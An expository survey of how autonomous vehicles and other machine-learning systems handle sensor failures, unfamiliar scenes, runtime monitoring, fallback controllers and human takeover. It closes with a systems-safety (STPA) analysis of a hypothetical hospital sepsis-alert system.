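Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, built a model called MoME with three output stages, one for cameras, one for lidar and one for both, and a router that chooses a stage for each possible object. They trained the router by removing each sensor a third of the time. MoME scored 71.2 with both sensors, 42.5 without lidar and 63.6 without cameras. It scored 50.6 when the lidar covered only a 120-degree arc, a failure it had not been trained on.

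Other designs make different trade-offs. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model scored higher than another model, UniBEV, with lidar alone (64.5 against 58.2) but lower with cameras alone (20.0 against 35.0). *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that its model keeps 85.2% of its detection score without cameras and 67.3% without lidar. The paper describes this as preserving essential safety margins, but a detection score doesn't measure how close a vehicle comes to hitting anyone.

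Bad weather can degrade both sensors at once. Zhang and colleagues' changes raised BEVFusion's score from 50.0 to 55.4 in the heaviest simulated fog, but only from 0.5 to 2.5 in the heaviest simulated snow, where the model still detected almost nothing.

### Filling in and repairing inputs

Another option is to estimate what the missing sensor would have delivered. Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch*, add a module that stores the detector's internal signals from the last six frames and predicts the current ones:

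predicted signal = last signal + learned change

The module also estimates how uncertain each prediction is and gives uncertain areas less weight. Unlike most dropout methods, it can handle moments when both sensors are out. Li and colleagues dropped each sensor's frames independently, so at a drop rate of 50% both were missing a quarter of the time. At that rate, the CMT detector's score fell from 70.1 to 27.2, and the module raised it to 44.2. At a drop rate of 10%, the module raised the score from 60.5 to 68.0.

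Predicting missing sensor input from stored frames works well for brief gaps because most objects keep moving as they were. In longer gaps the module has to base new predictions on its own earlier ones, so errors can build up. It also can't predict a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van after the sensors fail, because no stored frame contains that pedestrian.

A damaged input is often easier to recover than a missing one. In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) leave an already trained detector unchanged and train small modules to correct its internal signals. On KITTI-C, a driving benchmark with 20 kinds of artificial corruption, the modules raised one detector's score for cars from 34.6 to 54.7 in snow and from 45.1 to 60.3 in fog. On nuScenes, they gave no benefit when the lidar was missing.

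### Adapting during use

*Test-time adaptation* changes a model while it is in use. The incoming data have no correct answers attached, so the method needs a substitute for the error it would normally reduce. A well-known method called TENT uses the entropy of the model's output:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

The entropy of a model's prediction is high when the model spreads probability over several classes and low when it assigns most of it to one. After each batch of inputs, TENT reduces this entropy by slightly adjusting the parameters that rescale signals inside the network. This can help if the model's best guess is usually right, but otherwise it makes the model more confident in its mistakes. For example, a classifier that already assigns 97% to "empty road" on a black frame could move to 99%.

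Adapting detectors at test time has had mixed results. *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (2025) found that TENT and two other standard methods did clearly worse on corrupted photographs than the same detector without adaptation, while methods that retrain a detector on its own predictions helped. For lidar, *FIND* (2026) reports that existing methods struggle to recover performance at any level of corruption, though the method it proposes does better.

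*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested UniAD, a model that plans a car's path from camera images. Heavy image noise raised the share of planned paths that led to a collision from 0.29% to 0.95%. Adapting the model at test time lowered it to 0.72%, reversing about a third of the increase. On clean images, adaptation slightly reduced collisions across five models.

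Adaptation also complicates testing. Once the weights change, the vehicle runs a model that its engineers never tested, and adapting to ten minutes of fog could affect how it drives after the fog clears. Engineers can reduce this risk by restricting which parameters may change and regularly restoring their original values, but that also limits how far the model can adapt.

### Models for any computing budget

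A model may also have to run with less computing power, for instance when its processor overheats. An ordinary network produces no answer until its last layer has finished. An *early-exit network* has extra outputs attached to intermediate layers, so it can give a rougher answer sooner. An *anytime network* can give a usable answer whenever it is interrupted, and its answers improve on average as it runs longer.

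The shuttle's perception program has 100 milliseconds to process each frame, but on a hot afternoon it needs 120. An anytime version would be about five-sixths done at the deadline and could deliver its latest result. That result would probably miss a few small or distant objects, but a complete result that arrives late can be worse.

Kuhse, Buschjäger and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)*, added up to 15 partial exits to a popular object detector and tested it on everyday photographs. The exits more than doubled the memory the model needed but barely lowered its score when it ran to the end, from 67.6 to 67.3 or 67.4, depending on the training schedule. Stopping early lowered the score much more, to about 47 when averaged over every moment at which an interruption could come. A rearranged version gave better early answers but scored about two points lower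 at the end.

Current hardware makes interruptible networks harder to use. Programs usually send a GPU a long queue of operations and can't cancel it partway through. Kuhse and colleagues suggest splitting the network into chunks and checking for an interruption between them, but a complete run then takes longer than in an ordinary network.

Some early-exit networks stop computing once their confidence passes a threshold. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) found that such networks tend to be overconfident. It replaces the raw confidence with the accuracy that the network achieved on earlier examples with similar confidence. This correction is sensible for familiar inputs, but accuracy measured on clear days may not hold in fog.

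Language models can shrink in a similar way. *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models* (Rauba and van der Schaar, 2025) reports that halving one model's computation lowered its accuracy by five percentage points. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) produces models of three sizes from one training run, and *Star Elastic* (2026) switches between sizes while the model works on a problem. An overloaded service could therefore answer with a smaller model instead of timing out.

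For vehicles, the missing evidence is mostly about driving performance. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that researchers have generally judged anytime perception by detection scores, without using the detector's output to steer a vehicle. The effect of a lower score on driving probably depends on the manoeuvre, as it does with lost camera frames.

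### Larger models and unfamiliar scenes

None of these methods helps the shuttle understand the police officer at the red light. Supporters of the learning approach hope that larger and more broadly trained models will help, especially *vision-language models*, which learn from huge collections of images and text. No driving dataset contains every strange event, but internet text and pictures cover far more of them. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, calls such models particularly promising for rare and ambiguous situations.

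Some results support this. *Poutine* (2025) describes a vision-language model that won Waymo's 2025 challenge on rare driving scenarios by a considerable margin. But its training included 11 hours of rare scenarios from the same dataset, so the challenge was not entirely unfamiliar. *BLUE* (2026) evaluates a model that also uses language on Fail2Drive, a simulated test with animal crossings and completely blocked roads. BLUE completed 59.0% of the unfamiliar scenarios, while TCP, a 2022 model, completed 31.4%. TCP also completed only 39.1% of the familiar scenarios, so much of the gap reflects better driving in general.

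It is harder to say how much of this comes from model size. In *Less is More* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters did best on unfamiliar driving datasets, followed by one with 3 billion, but the two came from different developers and differed in more than size. The evidence that broader training helps is somewhat clearer. In the test-time adaptation experiment on corrupted photographs, a broadly trained detector did about as well without adaptation as the best earlier detector did with it.

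Larger models seem less dependable when the images are poor. Their general knowledge, about police officers for example, is of little use if the camera shows only grey. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) cites evidence that vision-language models make severe errors on degraded driving images, including describing things that are not there. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested planned paths in 64,559 cases under various corruptions and also found clear limitations.

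Larger models are also harder to run with less computing power. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers only models of up to 10 billion parameters because larger ones are too slow and costly to run in a vehicle. The model that best interprets an unusual scene may therefore respond too late.

### Simulated failures and real ones

Nearly all these scores come from failures that researchers simulated in software. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) examines how well such tests predict performance in real conditions. For models that label every pixel of a street scene, it compares scores on artificially corrupted images with scores on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

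The correlation between performance under artificial and real conditions was 0.76 averaged over all corruptions, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 for artificial brightness changes compared with real night. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Simulated tests are therefore reasonable for choosing between models overall, but a good score in simulated fog is weak evidence that the shuttle will cope with real fog.

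Training with dropout may not prepare a model for a failing lidar, which often delivers bad data instead of none. Park and colleagues argue that training with complete removal carries over to other failures, and the result with the 120-degree lidar supports them. Thai and colleagues tested the same model, MoME, with simulated crosstalk, in which spurious signals contaminate the lidar's readings. Its score fell from 71.2 to 10.8, about a quarter of the 42.4 it scored with the lidar removed entirely. Thai and colleagues' repair modules raised the crosstalk score only to 16.3.

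Small differences in how researchers simulate a missing sensor can affect the results as much as the choice of model. Li and colleagues report a score of 0.26 for CMT with cameras alone, while Zhang and colleagues and Park and colleagues both report about 38. The most likely explanation is that they tested different versions of CMT or represented the missing lidar differently.

Researchers can add each newly discovered failure to the training mix, as they did with missing sensors. This approach should work for crosstalk now that someone has measured it, but it gives up part of the original goal, which was for the model to cope with failures nobody had listed.

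### What average scores leave out

MoME's collapse under crosstalk barely lowers its average score, so a buyer who compared only averages could miss it. The model scored 62.2 over 21 kinds of corruption and would have scored 64.8 without crosstalk.

Detection scores also don't reflect how much each object matters to the vehicle, so missing a car parked far behind the shuttle can lower the score as much as missing one directly ahead. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a score that focuses on objects relevant to the planned path. PointPillars, a fast lidar detector, scored 39.0 on the usual measure and 8.4 on this one.

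This is a fault in the reporting more than in the training, and researchers can correct it. Agnihotri and colleagues also recorded each model's worst score across all corruptions, which predicted performance in real bad weather slightly better than the average did. But the worst score covers only the corruptions tested, and even testing every possible corruption would not show how often each one occurs on the road.

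### Faults that a coping model hides

The better the model works without lidar, the longer a lidar fault can go unrepaired. A fault that stops the shuttle gets repaired, but if the model carries on with its cameras, passengers may notice nothing, and the shuttle may go out again the next morning with half its former detection score and no backup.

Supporters can fairly reply that coping with a missing input and reporting it are separate functions. Ordinary software can count missing frames and alert an operator while the model keeps the shuttle under control, and a few seconds of tolerable perception may let the shuttle reach a safe place to stop. The model's internal signals are less useful as an alarm. Zhang and colleagues warn that their router's output is not a calibrated estimate of the lidar's reliability, and Thai and colleagues give a similar warning about a signal in their repair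 modules. In MoME, the router sent every object to the lidar stage when the camera input was missing, which a monitor could easily detect. In simulated fog, it sent 99% to the stage that uses both sensors, compared with 94% in clear conditions, so the same monitor would miss the fog.

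## Limiting where a system operates and monitoring those limits

A model trained to cope with missing sensors can still fail on a fault that its developers never simulated, as MoME did when crosstalk contaminated its lidar. Engineers who rely on operating limits expect every model to have some failure of this kind. They state the conditions in which tests have shown the system to work, and they design the system to hand over control or stop when it detects a departure from those conditions.

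The best argument for limiting where a system operates is that it makes a safety claim testable. A team can't test a shuttle in every situation it might meet, but it can test the shuttle on one route, in daylight, at up to 50 km/h. The National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because training trades accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. Limits exclude the rare cases that engineers already know about. For example, if a shuttle never runs in snow, its model doesn't need to handle snow.

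Robotaxi companies already limit where their vehicles operate. Smith's *Comparing Robotaxis* describes rides in early 2025 with Baidu's Apollo service in Wuhan and with Waymo in San Francisco. Apollo did not serve Wuhan's central business district, and Waymo appeared to avoid freeways even though California allowed it to use them.

### Writing down an operational design domain

ISO 34503, an international standard, sorts the conditions in an operational design domain (ODD) under scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) represents an ODD as a collection of statements about such attributes. The shuttle's ODD might include these:

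- Scenery: the route between the station and the hospital, on roads with a limit of 50 km/h or less.
- Environment: visibility of at least 60 metres, no snow or ice, and rain below 5 millimetres an hour.
- Dynamic elements: ordinary mixed traffic, with no procession or police-controlled junction on the route.

The shuttle is inside its ODD only while every statement that defines it is true, and some statements are much easier to check than others. A rain gauge can measure rainfall in millimetres an hour, but only the shuttle's own perception software can detect that a police officer is directing traffic at a junction. The National Academies point out that a detector built on machine learning also makes errors, so the system may not detect that it has left its ODD.

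The written conditions also only loosely match what the model learned. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) wrote an ODD for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Only 64% of the images in an existing training set fell within it. The researchers also note that engineers tend to use machine learning where they can't write a full specification.

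### How a lost component shrinks the domain

A fixed ODD assumes that the vehicle is fully working. Colwell, in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposed recalculating the ODD during the trip based on which components still work, and implemented this on a research vehicle at the University of Waterloo. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes the design. Health monitors report to a manager program, which works out the current restrictions. Another monitor checks whether the vehicle is operating within its specification, and a supervisor program then chooses the operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

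*Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, by Mut, Sauter and colleagues, suggests that a vehicle with impaired brakes could lower its top speed or keep a longer gap, and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre only if no adjustment is enough. Braking distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration. If the shuttle loses 40% of its braking force, it can still stop in the original distance by slowing to √0.6, or 77%, of its original speed, which lowers its limit from 50 to 39 km/h.

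The full set of restrictions for the shuttle might look like this, with illustrative top speeds:

| Lost component | Clear day | Clear night | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 km/h | 50 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Radar | 50 km/h | 40 km/h | No driving |
| Forward camera | 15 km/h to the next stop | No driving | No driving |
| 40% of braking force | 39 km/h | 39 km/h | 19 km/h |
| Mobile network | 50 km/h to the next stop | 50 km/h to the next stop | No driving |

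A shuttle with a broken radar can drive as usual on a clear day but not in fog. It can therefore leave the station in sunshine, but shouldn't if fog is forecast. If its limits rule out driving while it is on the road, it still has to get off the road using the components that work.

The table covers only single losses. Ten components can be working or lost in 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, so engineers need a way to calculate the limits. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, list which capabilities each condition requires and score how much each component contributes. In simplified form, they combine the sensors' scores q like this:

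combined score = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…

Suppose driving requires a score of 0.6, and in fog the radar scores 0.7 and the camera 0.2. Their combined score is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is enough. Without the radar, the score is 0.2, so the shuttle is not allowed to drive. On a clear day, the camera alone might score 0.9, which would be enough.

Ferreira and Fallahi add a separate check for each direction, because a vehicle with good sensing overall may have nothing covering its left side. They also set the requirement according to what the vehicle must do after the fault, since pulling over requires less than finishing the trip. They warn that the combined score is not a probability and that engineers must model shared causes of failure separately. They have applied the method only to an invented vehicle with illustrative thresholds, so anyone using it on a real shuttle would have to justify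 the 0.6 threshold.

### Monitoring components and inputs

All these limits depend on *runtime monitors*, separate checks that run during operation. A component monitor can check that frames arrive on time and that values fall within a possible range. It can also compare a measurement with what other sensors imply:

residual = measured value − predicted value

If the wheels are turning at a rate that implies 50 km/h and the radar measures 42 km/h over the ground, the difference, or residual, of 8 km/h shows that something is wrong, perhaps a slipping wheel. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) describes how software then classifies the fault's severity and chooses between driving on with reduced functions and manoeuvring to a safe state. US regulators have questioned whether Tesla's cars reliably detect partial degradation.

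Other monitors look for unfamiliar inputs, a task called *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*. One widely used score is the *Mahalanobis distance*. A classifier turns an image x into a list of internal numbers, its features φ(x). Engineers calculate the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data, and a matrix Σ that records how the features normally vary around those averages. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

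d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

score(x) = min_c d_c(x)

With a single feature, d_c is the square of the number of standard deviations between an image's value and the class average. Say the feature averages 10 for pedestrians, with a standard deviation of 2. An image with a value of 16 is three standard deviations away and scores 9. If the standard deviation were 6, the same image would score only 1. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which researchers often set so that 95% of familiar images pass.

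The method can detect only differences that appear in the features. The National Academies call deep-learning systems "lazy" because they learn only what their training task requires. A classifier that separates pedestrians from cars by outline may represent a police officer directing traffic with the same features as any other pedestrian. The score would then be low even if the scene were very unusual.

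### How well the detectors work

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested a recent version of the Mahalanobis score on 11 image classifiers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 64% of unfamiliar images that resembled the training classes and 34% of clearly different ones. Their own variant reduced these rates to 60% and 29%.

Detectors can also perform much worse in use than in reported tests. Many researchers tune detectors on examples of unfamiliar images and then test them on other images from the same collection. Lee and Kang found that one detector tuned this way missed 5% of unfamiliar images from the same collection but 35% from a new one, because it had largely learned to recognise the collection it was tuned on. The National Academies had noted more generally that an error estimate for a novelty detector assumes that the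 novelties in the test resemble future ones, which nobody can check before deployment.

Most other results use the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of 3.1 million industrial images, found values between 51% and 81% for objects similar to the familiar ones, and between 54% and 97% for very different objects. In a task with almonds, one detector set to accept 95% of the familiar images also accepted 58% of the cigarette butts.

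Those tests involve new kinds of object, but a shuttle also meets familiar objects under new conditions, where detectors often do worse. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports that standard detectors performed close to chance on small changes in the images, and that most reached an AUROC of about 74% to 76% on larger ones.

Bad weather and unfamiliar objects can also occur together. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied heavy simulated weather, blur and noise to both familiar and unfamiliar images. Detectors that compare inputs with training statistics, including the Mahalanobis score, fell to an AUROC of around 50%. In effect, the distortions made everything look unfamiliar, so the new objects no longer stood out. Their own method, which updates its reference points from the incoming images,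 beat the others by at least nine percentage points on one benchmark. But in their main tests, half of the images in each batch were unfamiliar, far more than a shuttle would normally meet.

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested detection methods on changes that occurred naturally between collections of satellite images. Checks on single images mostly took a few milliseconds or less, but their accuracy was modest. Checks on groups of images worked better once enough images had accumulated. A vehicle approaching an unfamiliar junction could not wait that long, but a fleet operator could run group checks overnight to detect that autumn leaves had changed how a route looks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, describes how operators use control charts, which have long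 been used in factories, to track such slow changes.

For safety, it matters more whether a monitor catches the model's errors than whether it recognises novelty. Dario and colleagues measured this on 2,212 synthetic runway images, using three monitors. One checked the aircraft's position and angle against the ODD, one checked simple image statistics such as brightness, and one looked for unusual signals inside the model. The figures are percentages of all images:

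| Monitor | Model errors caught | Model errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Position and angle | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal signals | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Combining the monitors helped because they caught largely different errors, but together they still missed half the errors and rejected more than three correct results for every error they caught. Dario and colleagues consider that loss of availability too great for a safety-critical system.

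They then corrupted the images. In the heaviest simulated fog, the image-statistics monitor caught nearly all the model's errors, but it rejected 95% of all images, including most of those the model had read correctly. Excluding fog from the ODD would have had almost the same effect. Under a moderate frosted blur, the model failed on 39% of images, and the same monitor caught the failures on only 6% of images and missed those on the other 33%. The monitor responded to how unusual an image's brightness, colour and edges were, which was only loosely related to whether the model could read the image correctly.

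### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms, because truly unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of these while raising false alarms on 1% of the rest. Out of a million scenes:

- 100 are unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 are familiar, and the monitor raises an alarm on 9,999 of them.

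About 1 in 100 alarms is real (95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%). If the shuttle meets a new scene every ten seconds for ten hours a day, it gets about 36 false alarms a day and a real one roughly every three days. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

These assumptions are generous. In Lee and Kang's tests, the Mahalanobis detector caught 66% of clearly different images and raised false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. At those rates, only about 1 alarm in 760 would be real.

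Waiting for two alarms in a row would probably help less than it would if the errors were independent, because consecutive frames look almost alike and whatever causes an error in one will probably cause an error in the next, as with two identical cameras. If the errors were independent, waiting would cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% and still catch 90% of unfamiliar scenes, so nearly half the alarms would be real.

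The proportion of alarms that are real also varies from day to day. If fog makes 1 scene in 10 unfamiliar, 91% of the same monitor's alarms are real. Engineers could therefore use a weather forecast to decide how seriously the shuttle should take an alarm, provided that the monitor still works in fog. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that many monitors would not.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. Thirty-six emergency stops a day would make the shuttle useless and might cause rear-end crashes, whereas slowing down for a few seconds 36 times would mostly annoy the passengers. Saving the recording for engineers to examine would be even less disruptive. The National Academies recommend this kind of "outer loop", in which operators collect novel cases and retrain the system on them. According to UN News, the new UN rules on automated driving also require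 manufacturers to monitor performance in service and require vehicles to store safety-relevant data.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Once a monitor raises an alarm, something other than the suspect model has to control the vehicle. A *simplex* design, also called *runtime assurance*, pairs a learned controller with a simpler one that engineers can verify, and switches between them. The switch passes on the learned controller's commands as long as the simple controller could still bring the vehicle back to safety afterwards. Sha (2001), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, gives a related example from the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller is based on the older and simpler control laws of the 747.

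For the shuttle, the simple controller might do nothing except brake in a straight line. The switch then has to activate it while there is still room to stop:

switching distance = v · t + v²/2a

Here t is the time the switch and brakes take to respond. At 50 km/h, with a response time of 0.4 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the distance is 5.6 + 19.3 = 24.9 metres. The learned controller can take any action beyond that distance, and engineers have to verify only the switch and the braking. This is why simplex appeals to people who doubt that anyone can verify a large neural network.

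The switch has to account for the vehicle's current condition. If the brakes have lost 40% of their force and the switch still uses a distance of 24.9 metres instead of the correct 37.7 metres, the shuttle will hit a stationary obstacle at about 32 km/h. The health monitors therefore have to send their data to the switch as well as to the driving software.

There must also be a safe state within reach. Straight-line braking is no rescue if a lorry is following closely.

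The hardest requirement to meet is that the switch have inputs that do not fail along with the main system. If the camera misses a pedestrian, a switch that relies on that camera will not activate. A separate radar would be little help in detecting a pedestrian. Dario and colleagues note that there is no straightforward alternative to neural networks for complex vision tasks, so engineers often have no simple, verifiable way to check the main model's perception.

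Runtime assurance works best when simple instruments can measure the danger. The US Air Force's ground-collision system for the F-16 compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It has saved several pilots. The system takes over from a human rather than a learned controller, but the design is similar. It would not help recognise an unfamiliar object on the runway.

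The backup can also have several stages. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) describes layers of software that move a vehicle from normal driving to a "comfort stop" and, if necessary, to an emergency stop. In one example, a sensor fails, and the layer that detects the fault fails before reporting it. Another layer shuts down the faulty one, and the vehicle begins a comfort stop. When the layer in charge of that stop also fails, the vehicle switches to an emergency stop. The design also starts a comfort stop if every part works but a checker finds that the ODD has changed, although verifying the layers doesn't show that the checker can recognise a change such as fog.

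In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021), a separate "Safe Halt" function has a similar role. It can engage when the normal driving function can't keep the vehicle safe.

### Handing over to a driver

Some automated cars rely on a person in the driver's seat as their fallback. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers needed about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. They needed more time if they were holding a phone or looking at something else, and less in urgent situations.

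The average takeover time doesn't show how widely drivers vary. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels roughly 800 metres in 26 seconds.

Drivers also need time to drive well again after they take the wheel. In another simulator experiment, Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering (*Transition to manual*, 2014).

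A handover can therefore work when the car has plenty of warning, such as when it approaches the end of a motorway or fog that other vehicles have reported. It can't work for the shuttle whose camera fails as a pedestrian steps out, because it has 0.77 seconds to begin braking. The driver may also lack the information that the automation lost, as the pilots of Air France flight 447 did.

Regulators usually require an automatic response if the driver does nothing. UN rules for automated lane keeping normally give the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop itself. A mandatory Chinese standard, published in July 2026 and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. Under this standard, if the driver fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside, but it may stop in its own lane if a severe failure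 makes the roadside unsafe.

### Remote help and automatic stops

A driverless vehicle has no one on board to take over, so it may contact someone elsewhere. In *remote assistance*, that person advises the automated system, which keeps driving, whereas in *remote driving* the person steers and brakes. Smith reports that Baidu used remote drivers with car-like controls in early 2025, while Waymo said that its remote staff gave advice without steering or braking in real time.

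The distinction between remote advice and remote driving matters most if the connection fails. A vehicle waiting for remote advice can keep itself safe if its own software can still interpret the scene, but a remotely driven vehicle loses its driver. Smith says that a vehicle that would be in unreasonable danger while waiting for remote help arguably belongs in the class of automated cars that still need a human fallback.

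*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem et al., 2026) identifies a gap in the common practice of using remote help to take a vehicle beyond its operational design domain. For example, a remote operator might guide a vehicle through roadworks that it can't handle alone. If the connection drops halfway, the operator can't control the vehicle and the automated system is outside the conditions it was designed for, so neither can be relied on to stop the vehicle safely. A second network connection helps only partly, because the vehicle's maker doesn't control the phone masts or how busy they are.

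Braking alone is not enough. In earlier simulations of an urban road, several of the same researchers varied how hard a disconnected vehicle braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and they judged straight-line braking unsafe under their assumptions. Stopping also causes wider problems when a whole fleet stops at once, as robotaxis did in San Francisco and Wuhan.

Brettin and colleagues would therefore allow remote operation only where the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without the operator or the connection, using a dedicated system if necessary. At the construction works, that system would have to perceive workers and barriers well enough to choose where to stop. This is much easier than driving through, but it still requires working sensors and some ability to interpret a scene that the main system could not handle.

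## Analysing the whole system throughout its lifecycle

Besides sensors and software, the fallback that Brettin and colleagues want at the construction works needs a remote operator who knows where the workers are and a technician who maintains the network. Both arrangements have to keep working when the road layout next changes. *Systems-safety* engineers count all of this as part of the system. In their view, safety comes from how machines, people, procedures and infrastructure work together, so a team can't establish it by checking each part separately, and has to check again when something changes.

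They point to accidents in which every part worked. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander during its descent in December 1999. No data came back, but investigators concluded that the most probable cause was a false touchdown signal. In their account, the jolt of the legs unfolding made the touchdown sensors send a brief signal. The software stored this signal and, about 40 metres above the ground, treated it as a landing and shut down the engines. The sensors had registered a real movement and the software had followed its specification, so spares would have behaved the same way.

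In 2004, MIT engineer Nancy Leveson proposed treating accidents as failures of control. Someone or something should have kept the system within safe limits and did not, often because it was acting on wrong assumptions about the situation. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon apply this idea to AI and argue that harm can build up from problems that look minor to each team, and that a change in one part can cause a different kind of failure in another. A team that examines only the model or only the dataset will miss both.

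### Known and unknown scenarios

Car engineers reached a similar conclusion about vehicles without faults. Their standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), ISO 21448, supplements the functional-safety standard ISO 26262. Schnitzer and colleagues describe its aim as minimising the situations in which a vehicle can't be relied on to do what its makers intended. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. For the shuttle, the result might look like this:

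| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Clear day, usual route | A police officer waves traffic through a red light |
| Unknown | A fallen kite on the road, for which the shuttle would stop | A mirrored lorry that the camera reads as empty road |

The shuttle's own engineers could not fill in the bottom row, of course, because writing a scenario down makes it known.

Engineers deal with known unsafe scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle operates. They look for unknown ones through road tests, varied simulations and incident reports, and each one they find becomes a known scenario. Flooded roads, over which Waymo recalled its robotaxi software, are now a known unsafe scenario. The standard requires engineers to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, not to eliminate every unsafe scenario. To do this for unknown scenarios, they have to estimate how many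 unsafe ones remain undiscovered.

### The four steps of STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, helps analysts find some of these scenarios before an accident. A hypothetical hospital system shows how it works.

The system estimates every ward patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. Every 15 minutes, it combines heart rate and temperature with laboratory results, including the white-cell count and lactate, an acid that often builds up in the blood of severely ill patients. If the risk exceeds 10%, the system sends an alert to a nurse, who examines the patient and calls a doctor.

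1. *Define the losses, hazards and boundary.* The main loss is a patient's death or injury. The hazard is a patient with sepsis who goes untreated. The boundary encloses whatever the hospital can control, such as the wards, the laboratory and the IT department, but not the viruses circulating in the town.
2. *Draw the control diagram.* Each controller is a person, a team or a program that directs something else. Control actions run down the diagram and feedback runs up. The warning system directs the nurse's attention through alerts, and an AI committee directs the warning system by setting its threshold and switching it on or off.
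3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* For every action in the diagram, the analysts look for circumstances in which taking it, omitting it or mistiming it would lead to a hazard.
4. *Identify loss scenarios.* The analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen, then write requirements to prevent it.

Drawing the diagram can already raise questions. Rismani and colleagues found that the order of the boxes depends on hospital policy. If doctors have to act on an alert, the software controls the doctors, but if they may ignore it, the doctors stay in charge.

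In the third step, the single action "alert the nurse" produces at least four entries:

| What happens | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| No alert | The patient is developing sepsis and the laboratory feed is down |
| An unnecessary alert | The nurse already has more alerts than she can check |
| A late alert | Blood results arrive three hours after the sample |
| An alert that clears too soon | Paracetamol lowers the fever while the infection continues |

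FMEA, which starts from a list of parts, would probably find the broken feed too. It would be less likely to find the overloaded nurse, since neither she nor the software has failed.

### A lost laboratory feed

Suppose the system calculates risk with a simple formula, in which the other inputs are normal and drop out:

z = −4.5 + 0.05 · (heart rate − 80) + 0.9 · (lactate − 1)

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

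A patient with a heart rate of 110 and a lactate level of 4 has z = −0.3 and a risk of 43%, so the nurse gets an alert. If the laboratory feed fails before the lactate result arrives, the software fills the gap with the normal value of 1, which gives z = −3 and a risk of 4.7%. The nurse gets no alert, and if she looks the patient up, she sees the falsely low risk.

An analyst writes the unsafe control action in a form that names the controller, the action, how it goes wrong, the circumstances and the hazard:

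*The warning system does not alert the nurse when a patient is developing sepsis and the laboratory feed is down, so the patient goes untreated.*

Several loss scenarios could explain this. The programmers may have filled gaps with normal values because the formula needs a number. The laboratory staff may not know that the warning system uses their feed, so they don't report the outage to the wards. The nurses may have come to assume that a patient is well when there is no warning.

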